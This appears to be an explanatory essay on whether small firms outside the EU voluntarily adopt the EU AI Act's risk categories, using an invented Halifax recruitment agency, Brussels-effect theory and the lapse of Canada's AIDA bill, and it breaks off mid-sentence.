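# Do small firms outside the EU adopt the AI Act's categories before any law requires it?

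## The EU AI Act's categories and the firms outside their reach

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few uses, imposes heavy duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses, requires disclosure for chatbots and synthetic media, and places few requirements on the rest. Many countries have no equivalent. Canada's draft, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), lapsed in January 2025. Privacy, discrimination, consumer and sector laws still apply to AI in these countries, but no general statute requires a firm to work out whether its software is "high-risk".

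Some firms outside the EU may adopt the AI Act's categories before any law requires it. Whether small firms do so is an open question. Small firms here are companies with fewer than 250 staff that buy AI tools and use them at work, usually without a lawyer or compliance officer of their own. Recognising one that has adopted the categories takes some knowledge of what the categories are, the obligations they place on buyers, and where the Act stops applying.

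### The risk categories

The EU last amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the old and new wording side by side.

| Category | An everyday business use | Consequence for the firm using it |
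|---|---|---|
| Prohibited (Article 5) | Software that infers call-centre workers' moods from their voices, outside medical and safety uses | The firm may not use it |
| High-risk (Article 6) | A tool that ranks job applicants' CVs | The duties in Article 26, postponed to December 2027 for this kind of tool |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | A customer-service chatbot on a shop's website | Customers must know that they are dealing with a machine |
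| Everything else | A desk-booking or travel-planning assistant | Only the general duty to support staff's AI literacy |

A system can fall under more than one row. A chatbot that interviews applicants and scores their answers is high-risk and also subject to the transparency duties. The Omnibus also added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A firm with an ordinary image generator breaks these bans only if it uses the generator to make such material.

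The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI general principles* (2026) set out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies when the AI is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to check. The second, which matters more to an ordinary office, applies only to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Those uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

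Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use its maker describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Human involvement, such as a check at the end, "has no effect on the classification", according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Article 6(3) lets a maker exempt an Annex III system that performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work, improves something a person has already finished, or looks for patterns in past decisions without influencing them. Systems that profile people can never be exempted.

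The European Commission's *Employment* page classifies examples of recruitment software. Software that schedules interviews or only arranges the contents of CVs in a searchable database is exempt, while software that scores or ranks applicants is high-risk. The guidelines are still drafts and are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are still the most usable part of the EU's rules and guidance for a small firm without a lawyer, because the firm can look for its own tool among the examples.

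### Provider and deployer

A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Most of the heavy obligations, such as technical documentation and quality management, fall on providers. The deployer's share is in the European Commission's *Article 26* text, which the Omnibus left unchanged. A deployer of a high-risk system must:

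- take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to carry it out;
- make sure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and if it presents a risk, suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities;
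- report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first;
- keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months;
- as an employer, tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace;
- tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them;
- use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires;
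- cooperate with the authorities.

Public bodies also have registration duties, and police forces need authorisation for certain biometric searches. Article 26 has no size threshold. Banks can satisfy the monitoring duty by following their existing governance rules, but a firm of 22 people has no equivalent option. Most of the Act's relief for small companies, such as simplified documentation, goes to providers.

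Some deployers must also assess how a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. Under the European Commission's *Article 27* text, this duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing. An ordinary recruitment agency does not have this duty. The assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it could affect and harm, who oversees it, and what happens if something goes wrong. The deployer then notifies the authority of the results. Since July 2026, it may reuse the relevant parts of its data protection assessment.

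Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and divides its duties between the makers and users of AI systems. The maker of a chatbot must ensure that people know they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious, so a shop that buys a chatbot should find the notice built in. The maker of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in machine-readable form. Users have the narrower duties of disclosing deepfakes, labelling AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest (unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility), and telling people when emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is used on them.

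Article 4 applies to every deployer, whatever the category of its tools. It originally required firms to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to drop this duty on firms and that the Parliament refused. Firms now have a weaker duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

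A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of building an agent to sift CVs. It is unsettled whether merely using a general chatbot for that job is enough, according to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm's briefing for AI providers. A small firm that becomes a provider could have to produce a provider's documentation for a system whose workings it cannot see, and the original maker does not have to help if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

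### When the Act binds a firm outside the EU

Under Article 2, the Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and any deployer established or located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", and this clause is the main difficulty in determining which firms are beyond the Act's reach.

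The provision was meant, at least in part, to stop organisations from sending European data abroad for processing and taking the results back, but its wording covers much more. Slaughter and May points out that a single AI-generated item made in the US, India or China and shared on European social media could bring the original provider under the Act. In its transparency guidelines, the Commission says that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not be enough by itself. It is unclear how a firm would prove that a use was unforeseeable, and other Commission guidance suggests that a line in the terms of use may not suffice.

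In recruitment, "used" could also refer to where someone reads the ranking, where the job is, or where the applicant lives. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026), a law firm's alert for American businesses, counts the applicant's location: a US or UK company that assesses candidates based in the EU "may be directly subject" to the Act. The alert also treats the Act as relevant when a Paris personnel office uses AI to decide about an employee in Britain. On that cautious reading, the Act could apply if either the person being assessed or the office using the AI is in the EU.

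### An invented example: a recruitment agency in Halifax

An imaginary recruitment agency in Halifax, Canada, with 22 staff, buys a tool that compares CVs with a job description and gives its recruiters a ranked list. The recruiters can overrule the list, and sometimes do. All the agency's clients are Canadian employers hiring in Canada.

Under the Act's categories, the tool is high-risk because it evaluates job candidates, a use listed in Annex III. It closely matches the Commission's example of an automated matching and ranking tool. It is still high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it. The Article 6(3) exemption does not apply, because the ranking influences who gets an interview and because scoring people on their skills and work history is profiling. The agency is a deployer and the vendor is the provider.

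None of this has legal force for the agency. It has no EU establishment and sells no AI system there, and its rankings are read by Canadians filling jobs in Canada. The firm has borrowed the label "high-risk" from the Act. Canadian privacy and human rights law applies to its work, but no general AI statute does. A very cautious lawyer might still worry that the Act could apply when an applicant lives in Lyon and wants to move to Halifax.

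Now a long-standing client asks the agency to fill two posts at its Dublin office. The agency ranks the applicants, most of them in Ireland, and sends the shortlist to a manager in Dublin. Article 2 very probably applies to this assignment, because everyone involved intended the output to go to the EU. The bans and the literacy duty would bind the agency at once. From 2 December 2027, Article 26 would also require it to put a competent person in charge of the tool, keep six months of logs and notify the applicants, among other things.

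The vendor may also now be a provider whose system's output is used in the Union, even if it has never sold the tool in Europe. The agency would need proper instructions for use, which the vendor may never have written. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that tools already on the EU market before the December 2027 date are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. A tool sold only in Canada would have no obvious claim to that exemption. The answer would be much less certain if the hiring manager and all the applicants were in Canada and only the desk were in Dublin.

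The Act never applies to the agency's Canadian placements. Still, the agency might give applicants for jobs in Halifax the same notice and oversight if it decides that one routine is simpler than two. It would be doing so voluntarily, although a legal duty prompted the change.

### Why a firm follows the Act, and how far

The Halifax agency could end up with the same paperwork for quite different reasons. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, a study of organisations in four African countries, separate direct legal exposure from contractual, market-access and reputational exposure, and they stress that a contract clause does not by itself make a firm subject to the Act's full obligations. Their scheme is built around pressure on firms that have some tie to Europe. A firm with no such tie needs a slightly different list, with four reasons on it:

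- **Legal duty.** Article 2 covers the firm, as with the Dublin posts.
- **Contractual adoption.** A customer, supplier, insurer or parent company demands it. A Toronto bank might write the Act's terms into its agreement with the agency.
- **Anticipatory adoption.** The firm expects this rule, or one like it, to bind it later. The agency's owner might have prepared for AIDA.
- **Imitation.** The firm copies a competitor, an adviser or a template, with no demand behind it and no forecast about the law.

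A firm's reason for adopting the categories predicts when it will stop using them. A firm that uses them because of a contract may stop when the contract ends, and one that uses them in anticipation of a law should become less committed to them if the bill fails. A firm that copied them from others may keep using them for longer than either, or drop them when it switches to a new template.

Adoption also varies in degree. Some firms only cite the Act, perhaps in one sentence on their website. A firm that goes further sorts its systems by the Act's categories. The Halifax agency, for example, would list its CV tool under "high-risk" and its interview scheduler under "everything else". A firm adopts the Act most fully when it applies the controls, by overseeing its systems, keeping logs, giving notices and suspending a system when something goes wrong. A firm can cite the Act for years without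 sorting its systems. A firm can also keep logs and have a person check the rankings because of privacy law or caution, without having heard of Annex III, so these practices alone are not evidence of European influence.

Surveys, company disclosures and contracts tend to capture one reason for adopting the categories, or one depth of adoption, and miss the others, so the later evidence has to be checked against the lists of both. A company report that mentions the Act shows that the company cites it, but not whether anyone there has sorted a single system into its categories, or why they would.

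## Why a firm would follow a law that does not bind it

The best-known explanation of why companies outside Europe follow European rules is the Brussels effect, a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012). A manufacturer that wants to sell in the EU has to meet EU standards there, and may find it cheaper to make everything to those standards than to run two production lines.

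People now use "Brussels effect" for almost any influence of EU law abroad. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, objects to this loose usage and separates four effects, starting with laws that explicitly apply outside the EU. The Halifax agency's Dublin assignment belongs in this first category, since the Act itself very probably covers it. Bradford's de facto effect occurs when a firm that has already changed its practice for Europe also applies the change to customers elsewhere. Her de jure effect occurs when other governments pass similar laws, often because exporters that have already paid to comply lobby for the same rules at home, so that their domestic competitors have to pay too. In her account, firms would prefer a different rule but comply because losing the European market would cost them more.

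### Bradford's five conditions and the Halifax agency

Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of her original article, sets out five conditions for the Brussels effect. Nearly all her examples are large companies, so it is worth testing the conditions on a firm of 22 people.

The EU's market must be large, and the firm must sell a lot there compared with its sales at home and elsewhere. When the EU regulated recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars, the rules influenced Korean and Japanese manufacturers with a strong European business, but American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars there, barely changed. The Halifax agency resembles the American manufacturers because it normally has no EU revenue. The Dublin assignment would bring in only the fees on two placements, and if compliance cost more than that, the agency could sensibly turn the work down.

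The EU also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write rules and the power to punish or exclude firms that break them. It has plenty of both, but no European authority can fine the agency over a placement in Halifax. The agency benefits from this capacity only through free guidance, such as the Commission's worked examples of recruitment software.

Strictness matters because a firm that meets the strictest rule usually meets the laxer ones too. The EU is stricter than Canada on private-sector AI, so this condition roughly holds, although following Article 26 would not satisfy the agency's duties under Canadian privacy and human rights law. Bradford allows that when each of two jurisdictions is stricter on some point, a firm that cannot separate its markets may end up following the strictest part of each.

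The rules must also target something that cannot easily move away, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. Consumers stay in Europe whatever the EU demands of sellers, whereas capital can move to places with lighter rules. Job applicants in Cork are about as immobile as consumers, so a recruiter who wants to place them cannot avoid the Act by moving its office. But the agency's usual applicants are in Nova Scotia, so it can stay outside the Act without moving.

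The remaining condition is non-divisibility, which means that a firm cannot easily follow EU rules in Europe and ignore them elsewhere, so it follows them everywhere. The obstacle can be legal, technical or economic. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the deal ended worldwide, although the American authorities had cleared it. Google found it difficult to isolate its European data collection and had to adjust its global operations. For economic reasons, Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it was sold.

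Labour rules are one of Bradford's examples of EU rules that a company has little reason to apply worldwide. It can follow EU rules on working hours and holidays for its European staff and local rules for everyone else, with little loss of efficiency. Recruitment seems similar, since the agency handles each vacancy as a separate file and could treat the Dublin files differently.

One of her cases involves small producers and supports the opposite conclusion. American farmers could in principle grow genetically modified crops for the home market and other varieties for Europe, but they would need separate fields, machinery, storage and shipping containers, so some decided to grow only EU-approved crops for all buyers. A 22-person agency with one software account and one set of office habits might make the same choice after the Dublin job. But the farmers were already selling into a supply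 chain that led to Europe, while an agency that has never had a European assignment has no European routine to extend to its other work.

The effect is more likely to apply to the vendor than to its customer. If the vendor sells the CV tool in Germany as well as Canada, it may ship one version to both, with automatic logs, an override screen and instructions that meet the Act. The agency would then have a tool built to EU rules, possibly without knowing it. The software could do some of a deployer's work, such as storing the logs. But it would still be up to the agency to give a recruiter the training and authority to overrule the tool, and to decide whether to stop using its rankings.

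### What forecasters expected to spread

The main forecast for AI is *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022). It was written before the release of ChatGPT, is based on the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act, and is mostly about multinational providers.

Their starting point is a provider that has already built an EU-compliant product for the European market and must decide what to sell elsewhere. It will sell the same product abroad if:

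*revenue abroad from the compliant version − the running cost of compliance there > revenue abroad from a separate version − that version's own compliance costs − the cost of maintaining two products*

The fixed cost of meeting the EU rules does not affect whether a provider offers the compliant version elsewhere, because the provider has already paid it. The choice depends on how much compliance costs per additional customer, whether foreign buyers like the compliant version, and how early in development the two versions must diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call a split near the start "early forking". A rule about training data, for example, may force a provider to train two models, which is expensive. A late split can cost very little. Tesla reduced the functions of its Autopilot in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

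| System or rule | Expected spread among providers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and other products under EU safety law | Likely | Makers tend to sell one product worldwide, and repeating safety studies is expensive |
| Some general-purpose models | Likely | Compliance may require changes to training |
| Tools for hiring, firing and allocating tasks | Plausible, with much doubt | It depends on whether buyers see compliance as quality, and on how regional the tools are |
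| Credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure | Unlikely | Markets or products already differ by region |
| Notices on chatbots and synthetic media | Modest | A notice is cheap to show everywhere and just as cheap to show only in Europe |
| Prohibited uses | Mostly unlikely | Companies can simply keep the product out of the EU |

Within the high-risk category, Siegmann and Anderljung thought the requirements on risk management, documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were the most likely to spread outside the EU. These are mostly requirements that providers pay for once. A company that extends human oversight to more countries, however, probably has to hire more people. This makes adoption by deployers less likely, since most of what Article 26 would require of the Halifax agency is staff time.

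Their doubts about hiring tools are relevant to the agency. Hiring software attracts bad publicity, as Amazon learned when news broke that its CV screener favoured men, so a vendor may want to point to the strictest standard available. But the traits of a good employee may differ between regions, which encourages vendors to train separate models anyway. Because the EU postponed its rules for hiring tools to December 2027, few providers have yet had to finish a compliant European version that they could then sell in Canada. The EU has required chatbot notices since August 2026, so those allow an earlier test.

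### The sceptics

Alex Engler reached a narrower conclusion the same year in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He divided high-risk services into those built into international platforms and those built for local use. LinkedIn's recommendation systems draw on one worldwide network of users, so a change made for Europe would be hard to confine there. But a developer that screens CVs for a multinational builds many models, for different jobs and perhaps different languages, and can apply the Act only to the European ones. Engler thought such a developer might keep logs everywhere, since logging is easy once built. He saw less reason for it to clean data as carefully or pay for human oversight where no regulator would check.

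The Halifax tool is much closer to the local case than to LinkedIn, and Engler's argument seems right for it. If so, adoption may be partial, and the agency may receive a tool with good logs but little else that the Act requires.

Engler expected websites everywhere to disclose their chatbots, because hardly anyone would build a separate one for European visitors. Siegmann and Anderljung replied that a company can detect a visitor's location and show the notice only to Europeans. A large company could easily do either. A small shop will probably keep the vendor's default setting, which favours Engler's forecast, but a notice that appears by default is weak evidence that the shop has adopted the Act's categories.

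Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that AI fits Bradford's theory. Social networks are hard to split by region because their users all depend on the same network, but he argues that AI applications are more like plug-ins. Customers can swap one model for another, intermediaries adapt the software to particular uses, and providers can easily sell different versions in different markets. He also argues that the Act is hard to copy because so much of it is procedure, with the standards left for later.

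Crum's alternative is "experimentalist governance", a theory from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this theory, regulators who face the same uncertain problem each try their own approach, watch one another's results and borrow selectively, and the EU is one of several regulators doing so. A firm could likewise take its list of sensitive uses from the Act and its risk procedures from the voluntary framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A study that looked only for complete copies of the EU system would miss this partial borrowing.

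His point about divisibility is stronger for applications than for the models underneath them. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and many smaller vendors build on those. If one of those few companies changed its model for Europe, the change could reach the Halifax agency through several layers of software, but the agency would still have no reason to classify its CV tool. Crum also notes that AI companies may welcome regulation because it makes buyers trust their products, a motive that Bradford's reluctant exporters lack. A deployer gains that trust only if its clients or applicants know about the rules and care about them.

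Another objection is that the Act is too confusing to spread. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reports that Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin sees a "patchwork effect" in the Act because it combines product-safety audits, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes in one statute. According to the paper, he also expects the technology to develop faster than the law.

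This argument applies better to parliaments than to firms. A government that copies the Act needs its parts to work together, but a recruitment agency can use the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and ignore the rest. Confusion does hurt small firms in a different way, because they have nobody to resolve it. A firm that followed the 2024 text closely would also have prepared for an AI literacy duty that the EU had softened by July 2026.

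CEPA's main finding is that few governments are copying the Act. It still counts Canada's AIDA as a live bill, but that bill has lapsed, which strengthens the finding. Such copying, the de jure effect, matters to a firm with no EU sales because it affects whether the firm expects a similar law at home. The more countries pass such laws, the more likely its own government is to do so.

According to Crum's summary, Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue that the Act may well become a global standard, but that it tries to protect fundamental rights with a template designed for product safety, and spreading the template could spread its weaknesses. An agency in Halifax, for example, could label its CV tool "high-risk", file the vendor's documents, and never check whether the tool ranks older applicants or recent immigrants at the bottom. Their argument gives no reason to expect fewer firms to adopt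 the categories, but it is a reason not to use the number that do as a measure of how well they treat people.

### Copying, learning and keeping up appearances

Market access cannot explain why a small firm with no European business might adopt the categories. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett, 2006) described four ways policies spread between governments. In coercion, a more powerful actor attaches rewards or penalties to the policy. In competition, a government follows rivals whose policies are winning them trade or investment. In learning, a government changes its mind about what works after seeing results elsewhere. In emulation, it does what respected peers do, whether or not anyone knows the results.

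Coercion, competition and emulation can be applied loosely to firms. A Toronto bank would be coercing an agency if it put the Act's terms into its contracts. An agency would face competition if a rival won clients by advertising EU-standard screening. It would be emulating others if it took its AI policy from a trade association's template.

It is harder to find firms that follow the law because they have learned from its results. The high-risk duties for tools like the agency's do not apply yet, so nobody has seen them work at scale, and a Canadian firm that sorts its software by Annex III today cannot be acting on evidence that they protect applicants. Siegmann and Anderljung make a similar distinction for governments, between imitating a law before its results are in and learning from it afterwards.

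In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field grow so alike. They described three pressures that can make organisations alike without making them work better. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from organisations a firm depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who do not know what to do copy organisations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professionals who share training and networks and carry the same ideas from one employer to the next.

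The agency's owner faces plenty of uncertainty because there is no Canadian statute to consult, and a scheme with a few risk levels looks reassuringly complete. Professional pressure is weaker because the firm employs no compliance officer trained in the Act. That pressure would have to come from a lawyer, a human resources association or the vendor's sales staff. Small firms would therefore probably adopt the categories later than large ones, and in whatever version their adviser uses.

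Small firms may also adopt the categories in their written policies without changing how they work. John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt formal policies because these make them look legitimate. When such policies interfere with daily work, the organisation keeps the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The Halifax agency could write a policy that names one partner as overseer of all "high-risk" tools, show it to the bank, and still let its recruiters accept the top ten names on every list.

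It is unclear whether small firms would decouple more or less than large ones. In a firm of 22 people, the overseer sits near the recruiters and would probably notice if a new policy had changed nothing. In a large company, the people who write the policy may never meet the people who use the tool. But a large company has auditors, while a small one can go for years without anyone checking its logs.

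### Acting before a law arrives

A credible threat of domestic legislation can lead a firm to adopt the AI Act's categories early, either in the hope of preventing the domestic law or to be ready for it.

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how an industry can prevent a law by regulating itself. In their model, citizens who want a law must spend time and money organising for it. If the industry first cleans up somewhat on its own, the remaining gain from a law may no longer be worth that effort, so the citizens don't organise. The industry then does less than the law would have required. It has a reason to act early only if the threat of a campaign is believable. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat. Firms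 reduced their releases more where membership grew.

An industry can try to prevent a law by regulating itself, and so can a company big enough to affect what legislators think of its industry. The Halifax agency is too small for anything it does to its CV tool to change the odds of a bill in Ottawa, and if larger firms do prevent one, the agency benefits anyway. Large firms also have a reason to publicize their principles, since legislators have to notice them for this to work. A small firm that only wants to be ready for a law can prepare quietly, and outsiders may never hear of it.

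For the agency, then, the question is whether preparing now would save enough later. A simple rule can illustrate the choice:

**Adopt now if K < B + q × s × R / (1 + r)^t**

- K is the cost of adopting now.
- B is the immediate benefit, such as better shortlists or a reassured client.
- q is the chance that a similar law comes.
- s is the share of the work that would still fit that law.
- R is the amount that early preparation would save once the law came.
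- r is the yearly discount rate, and t is the number of years until the law applies.

In an invented example, with amounts in dollars, K = 15,000, B = 2,000, s = 0.8, R = 40,000, r = 0.05 and t = 2. The useful saving is 0.8 × 40,000 = 32,000, which is worth about 29,000 today. If the owner puts the chance of a law at 60 per cent (q = 0.6), the right-hand side is about 19,400, which is more than 15,000, so the agency adopts. At 10 per cent, the right-hand side is about 4,900 and the agency waits. The break-even chance is about 45 per cent, so the collapse of a bill could reverse the decision without any change in the tool or its risks.

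Even at q = 0.6, adopting stops being worthwhile once s drops below about 0.6, which could easily happen if Canada eventually passed a law quite unlike the Act. A delay has a smaller effect. With the law four years away instead of two, the right-hand side is still about 17,800, so few owners should change their minds unless they take the delay as a sign that the law will never come. If the bank insists on adoption and its business is worth more than 15,000 to the agency, B alone exceeds K, and adopting is worthwhile whether or not Canada passes a law.

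Few owners of small firms will estimate q, but the rule still helps predict whether a change in the law or the market should make them more or less likely to follow the Act.

The calculation also compares adopting now only with doing nothing until the law applies, and leaves out the option of waiting a year before deciding. Adopting now has a net value of about 4,400 (19,400 minus 15,000). The value of waiting can be estimated if the 60 per cent figure is right, the owner will know within a year whether the law is coming, and there would still be time to prepare. On the assumption that the agency loses the whole immediate benefit of 2,000 by waiting, it would spend 15,000 a year from now, worth about 14,300 today, and only if the law is on its way. The expected value of waiting is then 0.6 × (29,000 − 14,300), or about 8,800, which is twice the value of adopting now. Waiting is worth more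 because the agency spends nothing in the four cases in ten in which no law arrives.

In this example, however, waiting a year is the better choice only if starting then would still save about 30,000 of the original 40,000. If the agency is about to sign a five-year contract for a tool that keeps no logs, next year may be too late. Some steps, such as listing the firm's AI tools or asking the vendor about logs before renewing, are also so cheap that there is little point in delaying them. An owner who follows this reasoning would do a few small things now and put off the expensive ones.

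### What the evidence should show

These explanations would leave different traces, which surveys, company documents and contracts could pick up.

- If market access drives adoption, firms with EU sales should adopt more than similar firms without them. Small local deployers should mostly have whatever EU features come inside their vendors' software.
- If firms adopt in anticipation, adoption should rise and fall with the prospects of a domestic bill, though a postponement should do less damage than a defeat.
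- Where a contract is the reason, the firm should use its client's wording and cover only the tools it uses for that client.
- Imitation should produce the same policy at firms with very different tools. Old text should survive in it, such as the AI literacy duty as it stood before July 2026.
- If decoupling is common, many firms will cite the Act, fewer will sort their systems, and fewer still will apply the controls. The gap should be widest where clients read the policy and nobody inspects the work.
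- If cost decides, chatbot notices and lists of tools should be fairly common among small firms, and trained overseers rare.

The hardest case to explain would be a small firm that classifies its CV tool as high-risk and pays someone to oversee it, despite having no European sales, no client demanding this and no domestic bill to prepare for. The firm might have copied the label from others, but imitation gives it little reason to keep paying for oversight. If such firms turned out to be common, the likelier explanation would be privacy law, human rights law or an owner who had seen the tool make a bad mistake.

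## AI laws that lapsed, shrank or were postponed

From June 2022 until January 2025, a small Canadian firm had good reason to expect a national AI law, and for the last thirteen months of that period it could read a draft list of the uses the law would cover. The government has since announced that it plans no AI-specific law, and the EU has postponed its own high-risk duties. So a firm that sorted its software by risk in early 2024 may well have been preparing for a law, but one that did so in late 2026 probably had another reason.

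### AIDA, from 2022 to 2025

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. The bill combined a new privacy law for businesses, a tribunal to go with it, and AIDA (DLA Piper, 2026). AIDA would have set requirements for "high-impact" AI systems, created a commissioner to help enforce them, and made it an offence to offer or use a system likely to cause serious harm. *Federal government proposes new law*, a summary by the law firm Blakes, likened this to the EU's approach, which was also still a proposal.

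The bill contained no list of high-impact systems and left the government to set the criteria later, in regulations. "When will we know what the bill means?" one MP asked in a debate recorded on openparliament.ca. Gilbert + Tobin's *Canada's proposed AI law* explains that firms would still have had to assess their own systems, and that anyone responsible for a high-impact one would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output. So in 2022 the owner of the Halifax agency could have learned that duties were coming, but not whether any would apply to the CV tool. The government also expected the duties to start no earlier than 2025, so an owner had little to gain from doing more than listing the firm's AI tools.

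The House of Commons finished second reading, the debate on the bill's principle, on 24 April 2023, according to the law firm Alexander Holburn. The bill then went to the House industry committee. On 28 November 2023 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee the full text of his amendments to AIDA. His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, explained the reasons for them in an accompanying guide (ISED, 2023).

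The amendments provided a schedule of seven classes in place of the missing criteria. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within a class. Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) prints the old and new definitions together. The first class was employment, which expressly included recruitment, referral and hiring. From that day the agency's owner could be fairly sure that the CV tool would be high-impact if the bill passed.

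ISED intended the new text to resemble the EU's. Duties would begin only when a system went on the market or into use, as in the AI Act, and a company that substantially changed a system would be responsible for the change. Firms would also need a written "accountability framework", which ISED compared to the quality management system that the EU requires of providers. The de jure effect thus partly shaped the bill. Champagne urged the committee to pass it, warning that AI systems would otherwise "remain unregulated in Canada for many more years".

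Critics were still not satisfied, and they wanted different things. Before the full text came out, Sookman (2023) argued in *Government proposals to amend AIDA* that the minister's plans did little to fix a "structural defect" in the bill concerning the role of Parliament. That complaint still had some force against the final text, which let cabinet add, change or delete classes by regulation. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce objected that the committee had allowed only five hearings after the amendments. In the second class, companies also disliked the word "services", which has no obvious limit.

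Other critics thought the bill too weak. In testimony also on openparliament.ca, a committee witness preferred the EU's version because it names unacceptable uses, such as social scoring, and the amended AIDA did not. The Assembly of First Nations protested that the government had drafted the bill without consulting First Nations. The podcast Law Bytes reported on an open letter in which nearly 60 civil society groups, companies, experts and academics asked the government to split the bill in two. More hearings or a separate AI bill would each have taken more time than the government turned out to have.

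Canada's Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, which ended its session and caused unfinished government bills to lapse. C-27 was among them, and the committee's study of it stopped (Gowling WLG, *Bill C-36 timeline of developments*, 2026), so no part of the seven-class schedule became law.

### AIDA's classes and the EU's list

The table compares the seven classes in ISED's schedule with the eight areas in Annex III of the AI Act. It helps show how much of the Halifax agency's work would have been useful under the AI Act if the agency had prepared for AIDA in 2024, and vice versa.

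| AIDA's proposed class | Closest EU entry | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employment decisions, from recruitment to dismissal | Employment | Very close. The EU entry also names tools that allocate tasks by behaviour or monitor performance |
| 2. Whether to serve a person, at what price and in what order | Essential services | AIDA's class covers services of any kind. The EU names a few, such as public benefits, credit scoring, and life and health insurance |
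| 3. Biometrics that identify people or assess their behaviour or state of mind | Biometrics | The EU bans some of these uses outright |
| 4. Moderating or ranking content on online platforms | None | The EU regulates platforms mainly through a separate law, the Digital Services Act |
| 5. Health care and emergency services, except medical devices | Emergency calls and triage, under essential services | An online health adviser that is not a medical device could be high-impact in Canada and outside the EU's list |
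| 6. Decisions by courts and administrative bodies | Justice and democratic processes | The EU also lists tools meant to influence elections |
| 7. Help for police officers in their duties | Law enforcement | AIDA's class is general, while the EU lists particular police uses |
| None | Critical infrastructure, education, migration | A college's admissions tool might still have fallen under AIDA's "services" |

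The agency's CV tool is on both the EU and AIDA lists, so its owner could have used either. Its interview scheduler is exempt in the EU, but AIDA's first class covered "matters relating to" employment decisions and had no exemption for minor tasks. ISED said that a low-risk use within a class would need correspondingly little effort. On that reading, the scheduler might have been classed as high-impact but had almost no duties attached.

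The second class would have caused small firms the most trouble, because many of them sell services. A gym that uses AI to set each member's price, or a garage that uses it to decide whose car to fix first, could have been running a high-impact system under AIDA. In the EU both tools would normally fall under "everything else", so an owner who had prepared with the EU's list would have missed them.

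AIDA would have let a firm use mood-reading software in a call centre if it met the duties for high-impact systems. The AI Act normally bans this use, so even complete AIDA paperwork would not have let a Canadian firm use the software in Dublin.

The duties overlap less than the lists do. AIDA's section 11 applied to whoever "manages the operations" of a high-impact system. That might have been the agency, which decides how to use the rankings, or the vendor, if it runs the software on its own servers. The bill also covered only systems in international or interprovincial trade, so it might not have applied to a tool made and used entirely within Nova Scotia.

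If the agency counted as the manager, it would have needed people to oversee the tool, a procedure for stopping it and reporting to the commissioner after serious harm, and records of what it had done. Article 26 requires something similar on all three points. AIDA would also have required the agency to:

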